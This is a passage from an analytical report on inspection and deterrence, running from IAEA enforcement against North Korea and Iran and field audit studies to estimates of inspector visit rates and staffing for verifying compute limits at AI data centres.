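Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem around the time the first inspection games appeared. In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), and an article, *After Detection—What?* (Iklé, 1961), he argued that whether detection deters violations depends on how other states respond. A state that is almost sure to be caught may still cheat if it expects to talk the others out of responding or to tolerate their response.

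According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would influence cautious states more than reckless ones, and that the injured country might not want to risk its other policies over a violation it could no longer undo.

Military responses could be restorative or punitive. A restorative response only brings back the situation that would have existed without the treaty, for instance by resuming nuclear tests after the other side has secretly tested. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the model, b is then zero and the deterrence threshold is 100%, so a violator can expect to gain unless detection is certain.

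Iklé's point is a little too pessimistic. It holds for a state that never valued the treaty, but a state that benefits from its rivals' restraint loses something when the treaty collapses, so b is above zero for that state.

A punitive response goes further and leaves the cheat worse off than before the violation. Iklé thought this would deter better, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. That country therefore has a reason to back down once the violation has happened, much as an inspector has a reason to skip visits once every site complies.

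Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had more ways to respond, including specialised treaty bodies, better-targeted sanctions and a larger role for the UN Security Council. But when a treaty has many members, any particular violation does not threaten most of them. States in the Middle East had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Roberts thought the outcome would depend on whether the major powers cared enough about arms control to cooperate.

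### What followed the IAEA's findings

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) describes the IAEA's procedure in five steps. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The board formally finds the state non-compliant, calls on it to correct the violation, and reports the non-compliance to the Security Council. Goldschmidt, a former head of the safeguards department, points out that the board must make this last report but has no deadline for it.

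| State | Finding of non-compliance | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | Security Council urged cooperation after 40 days; broad sanctions after 13½ years |
| Libya | March 2004 | Security Council welcomed Libya's cooperation the next month |
| South Korea and Egypt | none, despite undeclared nuclear work | board encouraged both to keep cooperating |
| Iran | September 2005 | report to the Security Council after 4 months; sanctions after 15 months |
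| Syria | June 2011 | no action by the Security Council |
| Iran | June 2025 | still no report to the Security Council a year later; UN sanctions returned by another route |

The board acted fastest on North Korea. According to the IAEA, the Director General reported on 30 March 1993, and two days later the board made its finding and referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea had already announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Resolution 825, the UN Security Council (1993) urged it to reconsider and to cooperate with inspectors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, later credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea's leaders to make concessions. But the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

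Iran's first case moved more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) dates the public controversy to August 2002, when an exile group revealed secret nuclear sites. By November 2003 the Director General had sent the board what Goldschmidt calls a damning report, but the board held back because Iran had promised France, Germany and Britain that it would suspend enrichment and accept closer inspection. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the exiles' press conference.

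Libya gave up its weapons programme voluntarily, and the IAEA's board reported the case to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only". The United States soon lifted some of its own sanctions. Such leniency makes abandoning a programme more attractive, but it also reduces the penalty the next violator can expect.

The Carnegie Endowment (2011) expected the UN Security Council to take no action against Syria because Russia and China had voted against the IAEA board's resolution. Israel had already bombed the suspected reactor in 2007. A violator therefore has to consider how individual governments might respond, as well as the formal procedure.

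Of the five findings in the table, only the 2005 finding on Iran led to UN sanctions through the official procedure within two years. The worked example also uses a figure of one in five, but five cases are far too few to estimate a probability, and in Libya's case there was little left to punish.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's second case concerned traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which the IAEA began to report in November 2019. The board made its finding five and a half years later, on 12 June 2025, but delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to give it another chance to cooperate. The next day, Israel began 12 days of attacks on Iran, which the United States later joined. The finding probably did not cause the attacks, since a campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to plan.

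*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The strikes also interrupted the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. With further enrichment, that could yield about ten bombs containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. The agency aims to detect any diversion of this material within one month, and it told Iran on 30 July that a check was overdue.

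Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn under an agreement signed in Cairo, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped almost all its work there. The agency reported in September that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

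Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on the day of the board's finding, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the Director General told the board that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the past quarter. By then the enriched uranium had gone unchecked for 17 months.

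Iran says the war has made normal inspections impossible. Its foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The US Director of National Intelligence testified the same month that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Without access, the IAEA can't confirm any of this.

The single-visit model treats the penalty and the detection probability as separate numbers, but Iran has repeatedly responded to pressure by restricting inspections:

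- In February 2006, two days after the board reported it to the Security Council, Iran announced that it would stop applying its Additional Protocol.
- After a critical board resolution in June 2022, it had the IAEA remove the cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement.
- It ended the Cairo agreement on the day of another board resolution, 20 November 2025.

Iran might have taken some of these steps anyway. But an inspectee that controls access can respond to a penalty by limiting what inspectors can see, which gives other governments another reason to hesitate before imposing one. An agreement could reduce this problem by setting a separate penalty for refusing access.

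A penalty also deters only if the state can avoid it by complying. Iran was keeping to the 2015 agreement when the United States withdrew in May 2018 and announced that it would restore sanctions. Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019. If a government expects sanctions or air strikes whatever it does, they give it no reason to comply, however severe they are.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through the snapback mechanism in the 2015 nuclear agreement. On 28 August, France, Germany and Britain notified the Security Council that Iran was breaking the agreement. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which normally allows a member to block sanctions, could be used here to restore them.

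Snapback raises z, the chance that a penalty follows, because governments no longer have to agree to impose one, but it doesn't guarantee that they will enforce the penalty. China, Russia and Iran dispute that the three European countries had the right to use snapback. Goldschmidt had proposed another kind of advance commitment, a standing Security Council resolution requiring any state found in non-compliance to suspend enrichment and reprocessing if it failed to cooperate fully.

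### What an AI developer could lose

Existing AI laws give an idea of the fines legislators have been willing to set, though they don't cap the size of training runs. MLflow, an AI software project, is the source for the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the EU's AI Act, and the other figures come from the laws themselves.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most serious violations | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
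| EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

For large companies, the EU's maximum fine is a percentage of yearly turnover. At the 3% rate, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. California's maximum fine is less than half an hour of that developer's revenue.

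If the developer keeps the forbidden model, the fine only reduces its profit, so a violation worth more than €600 million is profitable even if the fine is certain. If the overall chance of having to pay is 20%, that threshold falls to €120 million. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of a forbidden training run, but a few months' lead over competitors could easily be worth more than €120 million to a company of this size.

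The chance of a fine is also uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the EU's Code of Practice for these developers is voluntary and that the European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it. According to the newsletter techieray, binding rules on frontier models are arriving faster than their enforcement, and bans are coming faster than fines.

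Confiscating chips would be a heavier penalty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, so losing 100,000 of them would cost a developer around $3 billion. Confiscation would also stop the violation. Withdrawing a licence to operate could cost the developer even more. The developer in the example would lose €55 million in sales for each day it was completely shut down, and after 11 days those losses would exceed the maximum fine.

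But a shutdown would also hurt innocent customers, so a government might hesitate to order one. That hesitation would weaken deterrence, because a penalty twice as severe deters no better if governments are half as likely to impose it.

### What its government could lose

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the scale of some near-frontier models in 2025. Member countries would enforce the ban with diplomacy, economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt a forbidden project.

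Export controls could be a serious threat to a country that has to import its chips. They are less of a threat to the two leading powers, which would also be the first members of the council governing the agreement. If one of them cheated, the other could impose sanctions or resume its own AI development. Resuming development would be a restorative response in Iklé's sense, and the cheater would have a head start. A government that agreed with Scher and colleagues about the risk of human extinction would fear a renewed race, but it would also have little desire to cheat.

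Penalties may also come too late. Sanctions on Iran came 15 months after the board's 2005 finding against it, while a large training run may take only a few months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its chips could break out of the agreement quickly, leaving others little time to respond. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but they preferred to let people keep using existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification would be enough if governments had the will to enforce the agreement, though they say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

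### Redesigning the violation

After paying a fine, a developer might look for a version of the violation that inspectors don't yet recognise. If inspectors had found one oversized training run, for example, the developer could divide the next among several sites. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model this problem in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In their model, a regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm can pay to redesign a violation after each penalty.

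When penalties are capped, the model has three equilibria. The firm may comply from the start, violate until the regulator recognises the violation and then stop, or keep redesigning the violation. As a simplified example of how the speed of recognition could determine which equilibrium occurs, suppose a violation earns the firm 10 a month, the maximum fine is 30, and each redesign costs 10.

| Months until recognition | Profit from first version | Profit from each redesign | What the firm does |
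|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 20 | keeps redesigning |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | keeps redesigning |
| 3.5 | 5 | −5 | stops after the first fine |
| 2 | −10 | −20 | complies |

If the regulator recognises each version in five months instead of six, it has 2.4 cases a year instead of two, but the firm still violates all year. Jin and colleagues likewise find that, below a threshold, more monitoring may only add to the regulator's workload. In the example, the regulator must recognise each version in less than four months to stop the redesigns. If recognition still takes six months, a fine above 50 would stop the redesigns, and one above 60 would prevent the violation altogether.

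The threshold rises if the firm uses AI to make redesigns cheaper. If a redesign costs 2 instead of 10, the regulator has to recognise each version within 3.2 months. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the same reasoning to competition law and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams.

Jin and colleagues also consider a regulator whose staff must review every case that its AI flags. If the staff are already fully occupied, false alarms delay the real cases. In the example, a one-month backlog would increase the time to recognition from 3.5 months to 4.5, and the firm would go back to redesigning.

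## Evidence from experiments and real inspection programmes

The visit rates calculated so far assume that inspectees know the odds of a visit, weigh them against the penalty, and comply as soon as violating is no longer worthwhile. Neither the airport patrols nor the IAEA's visits had a comparison group that could test these assumptions. The best evidence comes from experiments in which students played for money and from field studies of taxpayers, village officials, mayors and factories.

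### Penalties in the laboratory

Tsebelis's claim that heavier penalties reduce inspections but not violations is hard to test on real crime, because many other things change at the same time as penalties and policing. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half played inspectees and half inspectors for 30 rounds, with new partners each round.

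The inspectees first earned money in a knowledge quiz. In each round, an inspectee could then steal from another's account, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee. The check always revealed a theft if the inspectee had committed one, and the inspector then received 10 points. A thief who was caught ended up 1 point worse off than an honest player in half the rounds, and 20 points worse off in the other half.

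In the report's notation, g is 5 and the penalty b is either 1 or 20. In equilibrium, inspectors should check 83% of the time under the light penalty and 20% under the heavy one, while the theft rate stays at 50% in both cases.

Rauhut reported the size of the effects in a 2006 talk, *Crime and Punishment*. The heavy penalty reduced checks by 15 percentage points instead of the predicted 63. It also reduced theft by 21 points, although the predicted change was zero. The following table gives his regression estimates for the sessions that began with the heavy penalty.

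| | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, estimated from the data | 69% | 48% |
| Checks, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Checks, estimated from the data | 58% | 43% |

Inspectors inspected less often when penalties rose, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than his model requires, and the heavier penalty did deter theft.

The inspectees also often chose the less profitable option. With a 43% chance of a check and the heavy penalty, a theft lost them 5.75 points on average, yet they stole almost half the time. Under the light penalty, a theft gained them about 1.5 points on average, yet they held back in almost a third of cases. They stole gradually less as theft became less profitable, whereas in the models behaviour switches all at once at the deterrence threshold. An inspector just above the threshold should therefore expect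 some violations, and a wider margin should prevent more of them.

The players may not have known the odds, since each saw only the decisions of the people they met. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, compared the players' choices with a learning model called fictitious play, in which each player expects the others to keep choosing as they have so far. He concluded that people learn only slowly in inspection games. Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who make random errors, and their results suggest that people are imperfect at both learning and deciding. They argue that punishment deters crime because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes.

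The inspectors had less financial incentive than the inspectees to work out their best strategy. A point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee but only 2 cents to an inspector, so a successful check earned an inspector 10 cents after costs. The different exchange rates don't change the equilibrium, but they may help explain why the inspectors responded so little. A professional agency with a tight budget might cut its visits faster, which would undo part of the drop in theft.

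Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) used an inspection game in *Encouraging compliance* to compare fines for violators with bonuses for those who comply. In theory, bonuses increase violations if the inspector has to pay them. Suppose a visit always detects a violation and costs the inspector 1 unit, and catching a violation is worth 25. The inspectee then violates 4% of the time. If the inspector also has to pay 2 units whenever a visit finds compliance, visits are worthwhile only when violations are more common, and the violation rate rises to 11%.

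In the experiment, fines reduced violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts. The equilibrium again predicted the direction of the fines' effect better than it predicted how strongly people respond to incentives.

### When the chance of an audit rises

The most direct field test of deterrence took place on Java in 2003 and 2004. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a central government audit. Olken randomly chose 283 villages, which learned after the grants were awarded but before work began that they were certain to be audited.

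Olken's engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and checked local prices and wages. From this they estimated what each road had cost and compared it with what the village had reported spending. The share of money missing was 27.7% in villages without the audit threat and 19.2%, or about 30% less, in villages that expected an audit.

The estimate ranges from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and on whether it includes side projects. The lowest figure could be due to chance.

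Auditors visited some of the villages both during and after construction, and others only after the work was finished. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have deterred violations, since auditors who came after the road was built could no longer correct anything.

A smaller increase in audit risk also worked in Brazil. In May 2009, the federal comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) reports that in this experiment, run by Zamboni and Litschig, the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The Brazilian and Javanese figures measure different things, so they can't be combined to show how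 deterrence changes with audit risk. But they suggest that a risk well below 100% can achieve a good part of what a guaranteed audit would.

Danish taxpayers also responded, but only where they had an opportunity to cheat. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

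Both the earlier audits and the letters increased the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that a third party, such as an employer, had already reported to the authority, because people hardly ever evaded tax on it. The independent record made cheating pointless even without an audit. The IAEA hopes for a similar effect when it replaces routine visits with wider information, although a government building a secret plant has no equivalent of an employer that reports on it.

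### What people learn from a visit

Brazil's main audit programme shows that past visits affect behaviour in practice. In theory, last month's visit should not affect this month's behaviour if an inspector makes a separate random draw each month and everyone knows the odds. Since 2003, Brazil's comptroller's office has picked municipalities in public lotteries, held alongside the national lottery in Brasília. It then sends 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for one or two weeks to examine how it spent federal money over the previous three or four years. By February 2015, the office had held 40 lotteries and audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

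Avis and colleagues compared municipalities facing their first audit with those that had been audited before. The lottery had chosen both groups, so the difference between them should be due to the earlier audit. Previously audited municipalities had about 8% less corruption and were 20% more likely to face legal action afterwards, such as a police crackdown or a conviction.

Mayors could work out the odds in any one lottery, but they didn't know how many lotteries the government would hold. An audit probably made future audits seem more likely. News of an audit had a similar effect on nearby mayors. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. Avis and colleagues found no support for the idea that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better.

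Publishing the odds of a single draw is therefore not enough if the inspectee doubts that the draws will continue. An inspector that has committed to its odds may still want to publicise its visits, so that sites not visited for a long time don't start to believe they never will be.

Avis and colleagues used their data to model mayors' decisions and simulate other policies. In the simulations, raising the audit probability by 10% reduced corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors, who could run for re-election, and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who could not. Raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% reduced it by 9.8%. The similar effects fit the single-visit model, in which a higher chance of inspection and a heavier penalty can partly replace each other, but the figures depend on how the study modelled mayors' decisions.

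Workplace inspections in California had lasting effects as well. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that had received a random safety inspection with 409 similar ones that had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

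A US Department of Labor review rates this evidence as moderate. Inspectors had some freedom to skip workplaces on the random list, and Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to construct the comparison group by matching. The effect may also have a cause other than deterrence. If an inspector notices an unguarded saw and the owner puts a guard on it, accidents will decline even if the owner never meant to break the rules.

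### When more visits achieve little

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money for the Javanese roads went missing. Olken attributed much of this to the weak evidence the audits produced and the rarity of prosecutions of village officials. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a purchase without written bids, which looked suspicious but did not prove theft.

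Of the possible penalties, officials had most reason to fear public embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. A village head could also lose the next election over the findings. Olken estimates that the audits reduced the missing share to about 6% where the head faced an election within two years. In the formula p(1 − β)z, Olken had raised p almost to 1, but the chances of proof and of a penalty stayed low except where voters could impose one.

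The same weakness limited the effect of a much larger increase in visits in India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial run with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat, in which 481 of 960 factories received extra inspections. According to the research network J-PAL, each of the 481 was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

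This doubled the rate of inspection, but compliance rose only slightly. The factories were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but the regulator reserved its costly penalties mainly for extreme polluters, and the random visits found few of them. For a factory moderately over the limit, b stayed close to zero, and under the single-visit model no rate of visits deters such a factory.

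When the regulator was free to choose, it inspected the factories it expected to pollute most far more often than the rest. Those factories could get ten inspections a year, while half of all factories got less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

This is strong evidence against giving every site the same odds of a visit, but it doesn't rule out random visits. An inspector can give suspicious sites higher odds and still draw the visits at random, so that every site might be visited. Choosing purely on suspicion is riskier when inspectees are strategic, because they can try to avoid visits by looking clean. That might not be very hard for a factory in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much factories polluted.

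### Moving to what inspectors don't check

The models predict that an inspectee will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, and the Javanese villages fit this well. The prices they reported were almost exactly right, presumably because anyone can look up the price of gravel. All the missing money came from charging for more material and labour than the road used, which is harder to check once the gravel is in the ground.

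Project officials in villages that expected an audit also gave more jobs to their own relatives. The auditors examined financial records and the road itself, but not who had worked on it. Olken takes the extra family hiring as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, although they might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work harder.

A drop in the violations an inspector measures is therefore an unreliable sign of success. Olken could see the shift only because he had surveyed households separately from the audit.

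### Warning and predictable dates

The audits in the Javanese villages worked even though the villages had months of warning. An official can tidy up the receipts before the auditors arrive, but can't easily thicken a finished road. Brazil's auditors don't depend on surprise either, because they review years of spending that a mayor can no longer undo when the lottery is drawn. In both countries the concealment time was longer than the notice, and in the earlier model a warning does little harm when that is true.

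Predictable dates seem to be a bigger problem. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption compared with reports released after one, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues contrast this with Brazil, where mayors could not anticipate the lottery. The two places also differ in other ways, so predictability may not be the whole explanation. None of these programmes varied the amount of notice, so the sharp drops in detection in the section on announced visits remain assumptions.

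### From villages to governments

The field results support the central prediction that violations fall when inspectees expect more inspections, provided that a visit can produce proof and a penalty is likely to follow. They also support the advice to visit sites more often when they have more to gain from a violation. In laboratory experiments, however, neither inspectors nor inspectees behaved at the exact equilibrium rates the models predict. A visit rate from the models is therefore better treated as a rough minimum than as the point at which violations stop.

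In these studies, a programme succeeds if it reduces the average violation among hundreds or thousands of people. An agreement among a few states or AI developers is different, because one violation could defeat its purpose. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of violating, and inspections cut this by 30%, as the audits did with missing money on Java. Each developer's chance falls to 7%, but the chance that at least one of them violates falls only from 41% to 30%.

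The penalties in these studies also came from a higher authority. Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction in Brazilian corruption to the legal consequences that mayors expected, which depended on federal police and courts. A national regulator can similarly punish a company, but no police force or court has comparable power over a state. The evidence from Gujarat and California therefore applies more directly to AI developers than to governments.

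Governments and large companies may not make the same errors as the Leipzig students either. They can hire people to calculate the odds instead of relying on 15 rounds of experience. They might then respond more sharply at the threshold, so a visit rate slightly below it would be more dangerous than it was in the laboratory. But their leaders may also misjudge how likely they are to be caught, and the choices of students with a few euros at stake are poor evidence of how those leaders would decide.

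Olken's engineers could measure how much cheating remained in the Java road projects because they could dig up the roads whether or not an auditor had come. An inspector of AI compute sites would have no comparable way to measure the violations it missed. If it visited too rarely, it might find out only when someone discovered a violation by other means.

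## Visit rates for AI compute sites

No agreement in force gives international inspectors access to AI compute sites. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Auditors hired by the companies they inspect are very different from inspectors who answer to a rival government.

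The closest existing practice to inspecting an AI compute site is an on-site check on exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe these checks as established and highly effective, but labour-intensive and best kept for high-risk exports. Nobody has inspected AI compute sites under a treaty, so any visit rate has to be calculated, and many of the inputs below are assumptions.

### What the proposals say about visits

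Most plans for an AI agreement include inspectors, but few specify how often the inspectors would visit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and five include tamper-proof cameras.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to giving a visit rate. The inspectors it describes would check chip identifiers, logs of the chips' activity, the site's total computing power and any signs of tampering. They could visit periodically, stay permanently, or arrive at short notice when someone suspected a violation. As a precedent, the paper cites New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 on-site inspections a year.

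The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no visit rate because verification at declared sites would be continuous, through some mix of inspectors, cameras, and power and network sensors. Each country would update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

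Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network monitors, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Visits are not one of the six, but someone would have to visit the sites to install the monitors and sensors and check that nobody had tampered with them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it infeasible to inspect every chip fully at short intervals, because there are already millions. They see three uses for visits:

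- confirming that all the hardware at a site complies with the agreement
- rechecking small parts of it after maintenance or a challenge
- inspecting at random, if some checks on what the chips are doing are possible only on the spot

They expect inspectors to learn few secrets by walking through a data centre. They also note that the time a state needs to build a nuclear weapon affects how often nuclear inspectors must check.

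Two other works consider what should trigger a visit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA sets the frequency of its routine visits by the type of facility, the amount of material and the throughput. For AI, the paper proposes adding closer scrutiny when, for instance, a site's computing patterns do not match its declared work. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They recommend continuous monitoring first, with visits to investigate anomalies and routine visits to the most important sites. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to request one when the suspect has a powerful patron.

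Much of the monitoring equipment is not ready. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty needs most, such as chips that meter their own computing, are the least mature. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites.

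### What a visit could find

An operator might move declared chips to a secret site. Inspectors could discover this by comparing a random sample of servers with the register. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers of eight chips each.

| Chips missing | Servers to check for an 80% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 |
| 200 | 78 |
| 8 (one server) | 1,000 |

Assuming five minutes per server, checking 78 servers takes six and a half hours. Sampling therefore avoids the full inspection that Harack and colleagues rule out, as long as the agreement can tolerate the loss of a few servers. Inspectors also have to confirm that each server they check works, or a replica would pass.

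An operator might also add undeclared chips. A sample drawn from the register can't reveal these, because they aren't on it. Inspectors would have to choose random positions in the building and check whatever chips they found there against the register.

Tampering with monitors is another violation that a visit could reveal. The evidence might be a broken seal, a camera that no longer faces the chips, or a cable that lets data bypass a network monitor.

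To catch a forbidden training run after the operator has stopped it, inspectors would need records that the operator can't alter, such as power readings from a sealed meter. The calculations below assume that these records exist and that a visit misses one violation in five (β = 0.2). Without such records, a visit might miss nine in ten (β = 0.9), and inspectors would have to visit eight times as often.

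### From the length of a violation to a visit rate

Baker and colleagues have in mind projects that run for several months, so a three-month violation is a reasonable first case. The earlier formula for visits at random moments gives about 3.5 visits a year for a 50% chance of catching it and 11.5 for a 90% chance.

To deter a violation, the chance of catching it has to reach the deterrence threshold. Nobody has measured this threshold for a government or an AI developer, so the table uses three assumed values: 20% (the penalty is four times the gain), 50% (the penalty equals the gain) and 90% (the penalty is a ninth of the gain). The lengths and values of β are also assumptions.

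| Length of violation | 20%, β = 0.2 | 50%, β = 0.2 | 90%, β = 0.2 | 20%, β = 0.5 | 50%, β = 0.5 | 90%, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 102 | 316 | 1,051 | 163 | 506 | 1,681 |
| 2 weeks | 7.3 | 22.5 | 74.8 | 11.6 | 36 | 120 |
| 1 month | 3.3 | 10.4 | 34.5 | 5.4 | 16.6 | 55.3 |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 18.4 |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The figures are visits per site per year. They depend far more on the length of the violation than on the quality of the visits. A violation that takes two weeks instead of three months requires 6.5 times as many visits, while raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 requires only 1.6 times as many.

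The 90% columns are out of reach if more than a tenth of violations are hidden where inspectors never look.

If we assume that governments need a month to stop a three-month violation, inspectors have only two months to find it. The required rate rises from 3.5 to 5.2 visits a year at the 50% threshold, and from 11.5 to 17.3 at the 90% threshold.

The length of a forbidden training run depends on the agreement's compute limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the time falls in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 28 hours.

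| Size of run | Time on 10,000 H100s | Visits per year, 50% threshold, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1.2 days | 271 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 12 days | 27 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 117 days | 2.7 |

Visits alone could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations at a site of this size. At a limit of 10²⁵, above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on developers, an inspector would have to come about every two weeks. Visits alone could hardly enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, which may be why its drafters chose continuous verification. A site with 100,000 chips could finish each run in a tenth of the time, so it would need ten times as many visits.

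### How many inspectors

There seems to be no full count of large AI compute sites. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI has identified the sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. There can be at most 2,020 sites with 10,000 or more chips, because 2,020 sites of exactly 10,000 would hold all the chips. The real number is probably much lower, because some sites are far bigger and many chips are in smaller ones. If we assume that half the chips are in large sites and that these sites average 20,000 chips each, there are about 500 large sites.

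A visit might take three inspectors two days, or six inspector-days. This is also an assumption, but it is close to the roughly five days the IAEA spends on each verification activity. The agency spent about 15,000 days in the field in 2021 and carries out about 3,000 verification activities in a typical year.

| Violation and threshold (β = 0.2) | Visits a year, 500 sites | Inspector-days, 500 sites | Compared with the IAEA | Inspector-days, 2,020 sites |
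|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 20% | 560 | 3,300 | 0.2 times | 13,500 |
| 3 months, 50% | 1,730 | 10,400 | 0.7 times | 42,000 |
| 3 months, 90% | 5,760 | 34,500 | 2.3 times | 140,000 |
| 2 weeks, 50% | 11,260 | 67,600 | 4.5 times | 273,000 |
| 2 weeks, 90% | 37,400 | 224,500 | 15 times | 907,000 |

Assuming each inspector can spend 100 days a year at sites, the second row requires 104 inspectors. About that many inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The third row requires 345 inspectors.

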